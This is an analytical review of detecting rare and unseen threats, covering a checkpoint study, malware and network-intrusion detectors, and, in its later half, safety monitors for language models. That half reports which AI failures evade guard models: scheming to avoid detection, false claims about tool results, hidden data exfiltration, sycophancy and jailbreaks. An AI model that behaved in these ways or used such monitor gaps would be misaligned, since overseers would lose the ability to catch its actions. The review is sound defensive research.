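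A detector built from known frauds catches a new fraud only if it resembles the old ones. An anomaly detector can catch a fraud that doesn't resemble them, but only if it looks more unusual than the rare, harmless payments that every bank sees.

A requirement detector looks for a step that an attack needs, so its recall can be estimated by argument, without examples of the attack. For instance, a thief who wants a large sum at once usually has to send it to an account that the customer has never paid before, whatever trick the thief uses. A bank can therefore expect a rule that delays large payments to new accounts to catch most such thefts, including those that use tricks it has never seen. It can then use its records to count how many legitimate payments, such as house deposits and builders' bills, the rule would delay. The argument may not cover every theft, since a patient thief could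 take the money in small amounts.

### The checkpoint study

Keller and Katsikopoulos studied a detection problem with almost no examples of harm. NATO soldiers in Afghanistan had to decide under time pressure whether an approaching vehicle carried a suicide bomber. Their guidelines listed five steps of increasing force: shouting warnings, showing a weapon, firing a warning shot, firing a disabling shot and firing to destroy the vehicle. The guidelines had no criteria for when to move from one step to the next.

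Keller and Katsikopoulos analysed 1,060 incident reports from 2004 to 2009, which WikiLeaks had published. Seven describe successful suicide attacks. In the other 1,053, the vehicle was harmless, but soldiers injured or killed 204 civilians. Soldiers mostly relied on one cue, whether the vehicle complied. They almost always used more force if it failed to slow down, stop or move aside, and they stopped escalating as soon as it did so.

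#### Why the reports could not train a useful classifier

A program trained only on the 1,053 harmless vehicles will classify every vehicle as harmless. Adding the seven attacks hardly helps, because those reports describe the damage but only one of the cues, the number of people in the vehicle. All seven attackers were alone.

Of the 170 lone drivers in the reports, 7 (4%) were attackers and 163 were harmless. A classifier that minimises its number of errors would therefore call every lone driver harmless. Keller and Katsikopoulos say that a model fitted to all the reports would treat them all as hostile, but it would do so only if the analyst treated a miss as more than 23 times as bad as a false alarm. It would then flag 15% of harmless vehicles. A Bayesian model could in principle add expert estimates of how often attackers appear, but Keller and Katsikopoulos found no such estimates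 in the literature or among the experts they consulted.

#### How the tree was built

Keller and Katsikopoulos built a fast-and-frugal tree before they obtained the reports. They collected cues from military publications and from interviews with German army instructors and soldiers with combat experience. The tree asks up to three questions:

1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If yes, it is harmless.
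2. If not, does the vehicle comply with signals to slow down or stop? If no, it is hostile.
3. If it does, is there any other sign of a threat, such as a match with intelligence about a particular car? If yes, it is hostile, and otherwise harmless.

The experts all agreed that several occupants were a good sign of a civilian vehicle, because insurgents would not waste two attackers on one car. They also agreed that a lone occupant was not enough to raise an alarm, since so many harmless people drive alone. The second question was about compliance, because soldiers need every vehicle to stop, hostile or not. The third question was meant to catch attackers who comply in order to get close.

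The tree combines different kinds of cue. A match with intelligence about a particular car is a cue for a known threat. Failure to comply comes closest to something an attack requires, because a car bomb has to get near its target and the attack can't succeed if the vehicle stops far enough away. Insurgents tend to attack alone so that they lose fewer people, but an attack with more than one person in the car could also succeed.

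#### The estimated fall in casualties

Keller and Katsikopoulos applied the tree to the harmless vehicles in the reports:

| Type of vehicle | Harmless vehicles | Called hostile by the tree | Civilian casualties caused by soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several occupants | 890 | 0 | 183 |
| One occupant, does not comply | 74 | 74 | 10 |
| One occupant, complies, no other sign | 85 | 0 | 8 |
| One occupant, complies, another sign | 4 | 4 | 3 |

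The tree's false-positive rate is 78 out of 1,053, or 7.4%. The test is fair in that the reports played no part in building the tree. However, soldiers wrote reports only when they had gone beyond the first warning, so the 89 lone drivers in the "complies" rows presumably complied with a later one. If soldiers had asked the second question straight after the first warning, the tree would have classified all 163 lone drivers as hostile.

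Keller and Katsikopoulos estimate that civilian casualties would have fallen from 204 to 78, a reduction of more than 60%. The figure of 78 is the number of harmless vehicles that the tree classifies as hostile, so the estimate assumes one casualty in each of those vehicles and none in any other.

The assumption about the flagged vehicles is probably pessimistic, because soldiers hurt only 13 people in those 78 incidents. The assumption about the others is optimistic, because soldiers would still have to make them stop, and Keller and Katsikopoulos allow warning shots in such cases. In the 733 incidents where soldiers went no further than a warning shot, there were 33 casualties. At that rate, the 975 vehicles that the tree classifies as harmless would add about 44 casualties, bringing the total to 122 and the reduction to 40%.

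Either way, most of the improvement comes from the first question, since 183 of the 204 casualties involved vehicles with several occupants. The reports contain 890 such vehicles, which is plenty of evidence about how many harmless vehicles this question would clear.

#### What the reports cannot show

None of these figures measures how many attackers the tree would catch. The first question would not have cleared any of the seven attackers, because all of them were alone. Whether the tree would then have flagged them depends on whether they complied and whether there were other signs. That information is not in the reports, so the tree's recall on the seven attacks could be anything from 0% to 100%. Keller and Katsikopoulos acknowledge that its effectiveness against attackers "cannot be quantified", though they think it would probably have made soldiers safer. The fall in casualties doesn't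 show how well the tree detects attackers, because a rule that classified every vehicle as harmless would do even better by that measure and miss every attack.

Seven attacks would have been too few even with complete records. An analyst needs around 35 attacks to estimate a recall of about 90% to within 10 percentage points, and collecting that many would take 30 years at a rate of seven every six years.

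A companion paper, *Tying up loose ends* (Keller, Czienskowski and Feufel, 2014), gives a hit rate for a similar tree, but the rate comes from a simulation. Keller and colleagues asked experts how often each combination of three cues occurred and how many of the vehicles with it would be attackers, then used the answers to simulate about 200,000 vehicles. With the best trees, the simulated soldiers hit about 80% of attackers and 2% of civilians, where a hit means killing or injuring the driver. The 80% mostly reflects the assumed effect of the weapons. If a disabling shot stops 29% of attackers and a lethal shot stops 72%, both together stop 1 − 0.71 × 0.28, or 80%.

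The simulation also assumes that attackers never comply and always travel alone. The experts had served in Kosovo, not Afghanistan, and Keller and colleagues warn that the estimates are unlikely to be accurate. They offer the tree as a tutorial example and don't recommend using it.

### How rare threats produce mostly false alarms

Even a detector with high recall can raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If π is the share of cases that are attacks, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

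πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

In the checkpoint reports, π is 7/1,060, or 0.66%. A detector with 90% recall would catch 6.3 of the seven attacks on average. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it would also flag about 53 of the 1,053 harmless vehicles. Only 6.3 of 59 alarms, or 11%, would be real. Other combinations give:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
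|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 6.3 | 52.7 | 11% |
| 50% | 5% | 3.5 | 52.7 | 6% |
| 90% | 1% | 6.3 | 10.5 | 37% |
| 50% | 1% | 3.5 | 10.5 | 25% |

The false-positive rate would have to be 0.6% for half of the alarms to be real at 90% recall. The tree's rate is 7.4%, so even if it caught all seven attackers, only 8% of its alarms would be real. An alarm with those odds can justify a closer look but hardly the use of lethal force.

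In practice, an even smaller share of alarms would be real, because the reports leave out vehicles that stopped at the first warning. If there were 100,000 of these and the detector also flagged 5% of them, it would raise over 5,000 false alarms for the same 6.3 real ones. About one alarm in 800 would then be real.

### Malware from later periods

Security researchers have much more data than the checkpoint study had, so they can simulate unseen threats by testing a detector on attacks left out of its training data. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested two published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, of which 10% were malicious. They measured F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real. With randomly chosen test apps, a linear model scored 0.91 and a random forest with different features scored 0.83. When the researchers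 trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split rarely tests a detector on families missing from its training data, which it encounters regularly in use.

A high share of malware in the test set can hide the problem. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware for both training and testing, the same two detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 on the later apps. A detector that flags every app would score 0.95.

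Retraining works only after someone has identified examples of the new threat. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to become stable. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of their paper, adds that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

A decline in later periods doesn't have to come from new families. *AndroTruth* (2025) tested how well programs can name an app's malware family when every family in the later test set also appears in the training set. Performance was still well below that on randomly chosen test apps. One method named the family correctly for only 11.5% of apps after 2020, and for 29.9% when the training data ran up to 2022. (The earlier split also leaves less training data, so change may not be the only cause.)

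New families are not always hard to detect. Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had flagged at first. Their detector's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.57 for these evasive files, compared with 0.90 for the new families. Rarity can't explain this gap, because the evasive files made up 2% of their test set and the new families under 1% of theirs. Many of the evasive files came from the same months as the training data. Detection depends on whether a threat's features resemble those the detector has learned, and a recent date or a new family name is only a rough guide to that.

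The hardest cases also can't appear as threats in these benchmarks. Joyce and colleagues count a file as harmless if no antivirus product flags it when they scan it again at least 30 days later. A new threat that every product still missed would count as harmless, and detecting it would count as a false alarm.

### Network attacks from unseen families

Sommer and Paxson explained in 2010 why machine learning struggles to find novel attacks in network traffic. Leaving one family of attacks out of the training data tests this more directly than waiting for later attacks, because nothing else has to change. When Zaro did this with four learned detectors, their average recall on the missing family ranged from 22.8% to 76.2%.

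Zaro also tested two anomaly detectors that learned from harmless traffic alone. An isolation forest flags cases that a few random splits are enough to separate from the rest. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct harmless traffic, and it flags whatever it reconstructs badly. All the detectors had a target false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows their recall on the four largest families:

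| Unseen attack | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding a server (DoS) | 99% | 98% | 4% | 4% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Flooding from many computers (DDoS) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Scanning for open ports | 48% | 10% | 6% | 7% | 61% | 18% |
| Guessing passwords | 57% | 4% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

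All four known-threat detectors caught every distributed flood (one sent from many computers), probably because the training data still contained ordinary floods, which are similar. But the neural networks missed almost all ordinary floods after training on distributed ones.

The anomaly detectors did worse on average, with a recall of 10.5% for the isolation forest and 4.6% for the autoencoder. The isolation forest caught 0.3% of ordinary floods and no distributed ones, although flagging a random 1% of traffic would have caught 1% of each. Yet its average AUROC was 0.88. Zaro explains that the attacks looked more unusual than most harmless traffic but not more unusual than the strangest 1% of it. Still, the isolation forest was the best of the six at catching port scans.

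Zaro tested whether these failures were specific to the method or the data. Zaro first trained detectors to identify the type of attack and had them also flag traffic they couldn't confidently classify as harmless. This didn't consistently improve detection. Recall fell from 76% to 67% for the random forest but rose from 40% to 53% for XGBoost. On a second set of recorded traffic, the random forest detected 83% of unseen attacks on average, XGBoost 71% and the convolutional network 29%.

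Some of these results conflict with those of other studies of the traffic from the first test. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest and LightGBM caught none of 159 examples from two unseen families, of which 157 were botnet traffic. Zaro's random forest caught 94% of unseen botnet traffic. The alarm threshold can't explain the difference, because the other random forest had an AUROC of 0.43, which is too low for any threshold to give high recall at a low false-positive rate. Zaro used a corrected version of the data and different features, and left out one family at a time instead of two. The choice of algorithm therefore explains only part of a detector's success with new attacks.

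*Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (2025) reports the opposite ranking to Zaro's. A neural network trained on known attacks lost much of its recall on new ones, while anomaly detectors still performed well. The false-positive rate may explain some of the disagreement. *NetVAD* (2026) recalculated the results of a published anomaly detector with an F1 of 0.91 and found a false-positive rate of 16.04%. At that rate, a detector would raise 169 false alarms and at most seven correct ones on the checkpoint reports. Comparing detectors by recall is of little use unless their false-positive rates are similar.

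### The missing comparison with hand-written rules

None of these studies tested a hand-written rule, an anomaly detector and a learned classifier against the same unseen threats. Keller and Katsikopoulos mention a test that did not involve an unseen threat, in which the task was to find unexploded munitions among 216 buried objects at a former army camp in Alabama. A fast-and-frugal tree found all the munitions with a false-positive rate of 3%, which matched support vector machines and beat learned decision trees.

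The evasive files of Joyce and colleagues don't provide a fair comparison either. Antivirus products combine lists of known threats, hand-written rules and machine learning, and the researchers chose files because all the products missed them at first. The products' initial recall was therefore bound to be zero.

Zaro's experiment could not have included the most promising hand-written rules. Scanning for open ports involves trying many ports, and guessing passwords involves many attempts, so someone could write a rule that counts a computer's attempts without having seen an example of either attack. But Zaro's detectors classified one connection at a time, and Zaro had removed addresses, ports and times from the records so that the models could not rely on them. The low recall on these two attack families may therefore be due to missing information as much as to the limits of learning from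 known attacks.

### What remains of the scarcity claim

The scarcity claim is about imprecise estimates, but an analyst with no examples of a threat can't estimate at all how it differs from harmless cases. Simple rules built from data, such as Take The Best and 1R, also can't learn anything about a threat that is missing from the data.

Simple rules still have an advantage because an expert can write a tally without putting a number on each cue. The checkpoint research provides a small test of how well experts judge the direction of cues and the numbers to put on them. Experts said attackers would be alone, and all seven were. If attackers were alone only as often as the harmless drivers in the reports, the chance of all seven being alone would be about two in a million.

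The experts' numerical estimates were less convincing. Those used in the simulation imply that one vehicle in 48 carries an attacker. The rate in the reports was one in 151, and it would be lower still if they included the many harmless vehicles that stopped at once. This case is only one example, and the experts knew a different country, but it fits the earlier finding that people can often supply cue directions without training data.

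Learned detectors can also vary greatly on unseen threats from one training run to the next. Zaro trained each detector five times, with different random samples and starting values. The transformer caught 88% of unseen botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four. The random forest caught over 80% of unseen port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. A fixed rule avoids this variation, but any mistake the expert made in writing it will recur every time it is used.

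Harmless cases are usually plentiful, so a model of what is normal does not have to be simple. A bank with millions of legitimate payments, for example, can estimate a detailed model of them.

### What remains of the change claim

The change claim depends on a pattern that both environments share, which for an unseen threat means a pattern that the new threat shares with the old ones. Ignoring the details of known threats doesn't help a simple rule if the part it keeps doesn't apply to the new threat either. Lin and colleagues' transfer ratio can't help the analyst choose, because calculating it requires cases from the target environment.

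We can infer what past and future attacks have in common from what an attack requires. If a car bomb must get close to its target, the next one will have to do so too. A detector for such a requirement can be simple or complex. For example, the bank's rule about new recipients needs no training data, while recognising accounts that pass money on may require a learned model and many harmless accounts for comparison.

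Without a requirement, the best available evidence comes from leaving out known families one at a time and keeping the cues that work for all of them. Zaro's results for six families range from 0% to 100%, so their average is a poor guide to the result for a seventh. The method also depends on the next attack resembling the known families about as much as they resemble each other.

An operator who can't tell which kind of detector will catch the next threat can run several at once, but the false alarms add up. If three detectors each flag a different 1% of harmless vehicles and together catch 90% of attacks, 17% of alarms are real at the checkpoint's base rate. With a single detector that had the same recall and a 1% false-positive rate, 37% would be real.

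## Safety classifiers for language models facing new kinds of failure

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and chatbots use one to write their replies. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and to be honest with users, but they can't anticipate every situation, just as a bank has no examples of the next fraud. Many developers therefore add a guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which is a learned classifier that reads a conversation and labels it safe or unsafe.

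Developers usually make a guard model by training an existing language model further on labeled conversations, so it is built to detect kinds of threats that are already known.

### One-number rules on a learned model

A monitor can also reduce a conversation to a single score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. This rule looks as simple as 1R, but the score comes from a neural network. Three common scores are perplexity, Mahalanobis distance and the output of a linear probe.

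Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gave the tokens that actually occurred the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T).

A text in which every token has a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity averages over the whole text, so a few surprising tokens make little difference. If 10 tokens in a 200-token reply have a probability of 1/1,000 and the rest 1/10, the perplexity is 12.6. With 100 such unlikely tokens, it is 100.

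Mahalanobis distance uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. From safe conversations, the analyst estimates the mean μ of these activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. A new conversation with activations x then has the distance

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A conversation with the values 1 and 1 has a distance of 1.03. One with the values 1 and −1 has a distance of 4.47, because the two activations rarely move in opposite directions. With 1,000 activations, the analyst has to estimate 1,000 means and 500,500 variances and covariances.

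A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples, including examples of harm. Like a guard model, it therefore detects known threats. The other two scores need only safe text, which makes them out-of-distribution detectors.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful alarms from these monitors either. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper on probes for language models that use software tools, cites an earlier study in which monitors that ranked cases well did not necessarily give useful first alerts at a low false-alarm rate.

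### A benchmark with seven withheld kinds of failure

It is hard to test a commercial guard model on an unseen threat, because outsiders don't know what its training data contained. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests the models on seven kinds of failure that they kept out of this set:

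- jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training
- false claims about tools, such as telling the user that a failed operation succeeded
- hidden tool use, such as sending the user's data to someone else without saying so
- computer code with security holes
- scheming, where the model's written reasoning shows a harmful plan and an intention to avoid detection
- extreme sycophancy, or flattering users instead of telling them the truth
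- controlling replies, which push users into actions that harm them.

The guard models are built on language models whose original training data may have included similar material. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly from later training, which the researchers controlled.

They tested each guard model alone and in combination with perplexity, Mahalanobis distance or both. The combined score is

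guard score + λ × novelty score,

where λ is the largest value that doesn't reduce recall on familiar failures. They then set one threshold for the combined score, so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations. This avoids the problem of several detectors each adding their own false alarms, at least on familiar conversations. With Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters, recall was:

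| Kind of failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
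| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven withheld kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but their average includes the familiar failures. Over the seven withheld kinds alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. That improvement is about one percentage point larger, but even the best combination misses about three in five of the new failures.

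Nearly every method missed three of the seven kinds. Among the nine methods Feng and colleagues tried with this base model, the highest recall was 1.8% on insecure code, 2.7% on false claims about tools and 14.7% on hidden tool use. Flagging a random 1% of conversations would catch 1% of each kind, so the guard model did no better than chance on insecure code and false claims about tools. The researchers explain that the guard model learned to treat tool use as safe because the tools always worked in the training data. Perplexity doesn't help much with false claims about tools because only a few tokens are surprising.

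Controlling replies, the easiest withheld kind of failure, may also have been the least new. Feng and colleagues had a language model check the training conversations for the features that define each withheld kind. It found controlling replies in 7.8% of the conversations, and no other kind in more than 2.9%. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to the checking model's mistakes.

The benefit of the novelty detectors also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, adding both detectors raises the average over all eight test sets only from 33.7% to 35.5%. A busy service might need an even lower rate because harmful conversations are rare.

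### Novelty detectors, larger models and more varied data

Feng and colleagues say that adding novelty detection improves recall more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. This is true of the Qwen2.5 models they tested, but not of the Gemma models. Over the seven withheld kinds of failure, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters reaches 29.9% recall with both novelty detectors, and the 32-billion model reaches 28.5% without them. The smallest Gemma model (2 billion) reaches 27.4% with both detectors, and the largest (27 billion) reaches 32.9% without them.

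More varied training data helped more than the novelty detectors. For each withheld kind of failure, Feng and colleagues trained another guard model on the original data plus the other six kinds. With Gemma 2 9B, average recall on the withheld kind was 51.8%, against 39.2% from adding both novelty detectors. The extra data also gave higher average recall with each of the other five base models. However, a few kinds accounted for much of the improvement. Recall on scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6% and on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 40.7%, but recall on insecure code reached only 1.9%.

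Some of this improvement comes from the similarity between the two kinds of tool failure in the test sets. To measure the effect of variety alone, Feng and colleagues trained six separate guard models, each with one of the other kinds of failure added to its training data, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. For most kinds, the single model trained on varied data did about as well as the six together, so they conclude that variety is not a reliable remedy. But each of the six models can flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%. The comparison therefore favours the six models and probably understates the value of variety.

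A developer can add only failures that someone has already identified. A novelty detector doesn't have this limitation, and the developer can use both.

### False alarms on harmless novelty

To measure the cost of novelty detection, Feng and colleagues had a program translate safe conversations from the familiar test set into Swahili. The content was as harmless as before, but the training data contained almost no Swahili. They kept the thresholds that gave a 1% false-positive rate on familiar conversations, and tested 500 of the translations:

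| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Share of harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| Guard model with perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard model with distance | 98.4% |
| Guard model with both | 97.8% |
| Guard model with distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

Suppose a chatbot has a million harmless conversations a day, 1% of them in Swahili. The monitor that uses Mahalanobis distance would flag 9,840 of the 10,000 Swahili conversations and 9,900 of the 990,000 others. If a flag blocked the reply, Swahili speakers would hardly be able to use the service.

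Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that define "normal" removed most of these alarms, and average recall over the eight test sets stayed at 44.8%. Twenty examples can matter among tens of thousands because covariance depends on squared distances. Suppose 20,000 ordinary conversations have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and Swahili ones lie 500 units away. Adding 20 Swahili conversations raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 250, which reduces their distance from 500 standard deviations to about 32.

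A larger variance in the Swahili direction brings every Swahili conversation closer to normal, including harmful ones, which the monitor may then miss. MOOD contains no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the unchanged recall doesn't show whether the monitor would still catch them. The repair also works for only one kind of novelty at a time. A developer can't collect 20 examples in advance without knowing what will cause the next wave of alarms, such as a new file format.

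### Modelling only typical safe use

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a detector that learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no examples of harm. Three language models each convert a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each embedding, T3 calculates four measures of the prompt's position relative to its nearest neighbours among the safe prompts. It then flags prompts whose 12 measures are unusual.

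Using embeddings does not guarantee good detection. Ganguly and colleagues fitted a mixture of normal distributions directly to one model's embeddings, and this detector had an AUROC of 0.62 on a set of toxic online comments. The same kind of mixture fitted to T3's 12 measures reached 0.92. Both detectors compare one score with one threshold, so the difference comes from the steps that produce the score.

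On six sets of toxic or hateful text, one version of T3 flagged between 2.0% and 18.6% of safe prompts at the threshold where it caught 95% of harmful ones. The figure for Llama Guard 3 was 100% on every set, mostly because it gave only yes-or-no answers. If such a detector catches fewer than 95% of harmful prompts, it can reach 95% only by flagging everything. When Ganguly and colleagues used Llama Guard 3's probabilities instead, the figures fell to between 49% and 83%, still far above T3's.

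T3 did much less well on harmful requests in everyday language, which can look entirely typical. At 95% recall, even the better of its two versions flagged 78% of safe prompts on BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions and answers, and 81% on XSTest, a set of borderline prompts. Two other guard models did better on one set each. PolyGuard flagged 73% on BeaverTails, and DuoGuard flagged 78% on XSTest.

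The results are also hard to interpret because Ganguly and colleagues took the safe test prompts from the same three collections as the training prompts, and the harmful ones from other datasets. A detector could therefore do well by recognising text from a different source, whether or not it was harmful. This matters most for their claim that T3 works in more than 14 languages after training only on English. T3 separated harmful prompts in other languages from safe English ones, which doesn't show that it would let harmless prompts in other languages through. In MOOD, a distance detector had failed to let such prompts through.

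OR-Bench, which contains safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, is a fairer test of how classifiers handle unfamiliar but harmless text. T3's better version had a false-positive rate of 22.2% at 95% recall, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard 3. T3 therefore seems good at detecting text unlike ordinary instructions, but there is less evidence that it can tell which of those texts are harmful.

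### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) studied an alarm rule for a monitor that receives a safety score after every step of a reply or conversation. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. Longer conversations give it more chances to raise a false alarm. If each step independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten steps would be 9.6%. They therefore calibrate the threshold on whole conversations.

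Suppose an operator has n safe conversations for calibration, and a given threshold would flag k of them. To keep the expected false-positive rate at or below ε, the operator chooses the highest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 999 safe conversations for calibration and a 1% limit on false alarms, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible calibration samples. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 1% needs at least 299 safe conversations, even if the monitor flags none of them, because a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag none of 299 with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%.

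Schirmer and colleagues compared this threshold rule with sequential tests, which estimate how the scores are distributed at each step and accumulate evidence as the conversation continues. One version of the sequential test caught the most failures in conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful replies, while the threshold caught the most in a second set of harmful replies. The threshold raised its alarms earlier in both sets. For wrong answers to mathematical problems, it raised them about halfway through the solution.

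The choice of score mattered more than the choice of alarm rule. At a false-positive rate of around 30% in the mathematical test, a score from a model trained to check solutions caught over 90% of wrong answers, while a score from the answering model's own token probabilities caught about half. Both scores fed into the same alarm rules, so a better rule could not make up for a weaker score.

The guarantee requires the calibration conversations to come from the same distribution as the later ones. A random split of old conversations meets this condition, but a change in users or languages can violate it, as the jump from 1% to 98.4% in MOOD illustrates. The guarantee also covers only false alarms on safe conversations, not recall on new failures.

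### Jailbreaks over ten months

Some new attacks resemble old ones closely enough that a detector trained on the old ones still catches them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Retraining the detector every week on its own predictions, as if they were all correct, reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This required no human labels after the first month, and it worked as well as retraining every week on human labels for all the earlier data.

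The method depends on attacks changing gradually. The detector flags a new attack that shares most of its wording with a known one, adds it to the training data and so learns the new part. If an attack shares nothing with known ones, the detector labels it harmless, and the next version is trained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that self-training would fail in that case.

Piet and colleagues also built their dataset in a way that may make change look more gradual than it is. They made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining just 76 templates with different harmful requests. They sampled the templates by popularity on a website, so the same ones recur for weeks. They also assume that attackers don't know about the detector and don't adapt to it.

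A second detector, built for attacks unlike any known one, tests what a prompt does and ignores its wording. It runs only on prompts that have already led to a harmful reply. One language model separates the reusable part of the prompt from the particular request. The detector then combines the reusable part with each of ten other harmful requests, all from different categories, and sends the resulting prompts to another model. It raises an alarm if the number of harm categories in the replies reaches a cut-off.

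This is a requirement detector because it tests for something a general-purpose jailbreak needs, the ability to work with many different requests. Its last step is an equally weighted count, but that count depends on several learned models, including the one that judges whether a reply is harmful.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the behaviour-based detector missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had led to harmful replies, while the retrained detector missed 0.2%. However, the behaviour-based detector caught some computer-generated attacks that the retrained one missed. Piet and colleagues suggest using the behaviour-based detector to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, and the retrained detector to block familiar ones.

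### Word counts against language models

An earlier guard, *MoJE* (Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024), used counts of each word in a prompt instead of a language model. It had a separate classifier for each of four collections of attacks and raised an alarm if any of the four gave a probability of at least 50%. On held-out prompts from the same collections, it caught 90% of attacks, compared with 36% for the Llama Guard of the time.

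On three new collections, the order was reversed:

| Recall on a new collection | Word counts | Word counts after retraining | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AART | 7% | 94% | 84% |
| AttaQ | 0% | 60% | 85% |
| XSTest | 0% | 47% | 78% |

"After retraining" means after Cornacchia and colleagues added one classifier for each new collection. They present this as an advantage of the design, because adding a small classifier takes far fewer resources than retraining a language model. But like other retraining, adding a classifier requires labelled examples of the new attack.

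The word-count classifiers are another example of models that are simple in form but aren't simple rules, since they used 30,298 features. Llama Guard has far more parameters, but it was first trained on general text, which lets it relate different wordings of the same request. It may also have seen prompts like those in the new collections, because Cornacchia and colleagues could not check its training data to rule this out.

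### General models as monitors

If knowledge of language helps a guard model with unfamiliar requests, a more capable general model might do better still. BELLS, a benchmark from 2025, supports this. Leading general models from early that year, simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, did better overall than specialised monitoring products. Some of the specialised products missed harmful questions that users asked directly, but flagged harmless requests, even for a recipe, when they were written as a known jailbreak. Those products had apparently learned to recognise the form of an attack rather than harmful content.

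The comparison is less one-sided than it sounds, because some of the products were designed to detect only jailbreaks, not direct questions. The overall score also left out harmless requests in jailbreak form. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results are weak evidence of how today's products and general models compare.

MOOD provides some newer evidence from smaller models. Feng and colleagues trained six open models to follow general instructions, without specialised safety data, and had them rate each conversation from 0 to 100 against a written set of principles. Gemma 2 9B had an average recall of 18.2% over the eight test sets, less than half that of the guard model. The other five models detected no failures on any test set, including familiar ones.

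Feng and colleagues attribute the poor results to occasional very low ratings for safe conversations. If more than 1% of safe conversations get the lowest possible rating, no threshold can catch anything at a 1% false-positive rate. A model might therefore rate most conversations well and still be useless as an alarm at this setting. Gemma's ratings did catch 14.7% of hidden tool use, more than any other method with that base model and five times as much as the guard model. The largest of the six models has only 32 billion parameters, so their poor results don't contradict BELLS's finding about leading general models.

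### What is simple here and what is learned

Those of these monitors that use one score and one threshold have a simple alarm rule. The operator estimates the threshold from safe conversations, which are plentiful, and MOOD's combined monitors add one more number, λ. Everything that determines which conversations score high is learned. A perplexity threshold relies on all the weights of a language model, just as the bank's rule of flagging every payment with a network score above 0.8 relied on all the network's weights.

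Feng and colleagues incidentally tested how much depends on the learned part of the rule. They calculated the simple part, Mahalanobis distance, in the same way from the activations of the original Gemma model and from those of the guard model they had trained from it. Adding the distance to the guard score raised average recall on the seven withheld kinds from 31.3% to 32.1% with the original model's activations, and to 38.1% with the guard model's.

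These studies therefore give little support to the idea that estimating less makes a safety monitor better at catching new failures. The scarcity claim applies to the threshold, since Schirmer and colleagues' single-number threshold did about as well as a more elaborate test. The change claim would hold only if the score left out features specific to known failures, and a simple alarm rule can't ensure that.

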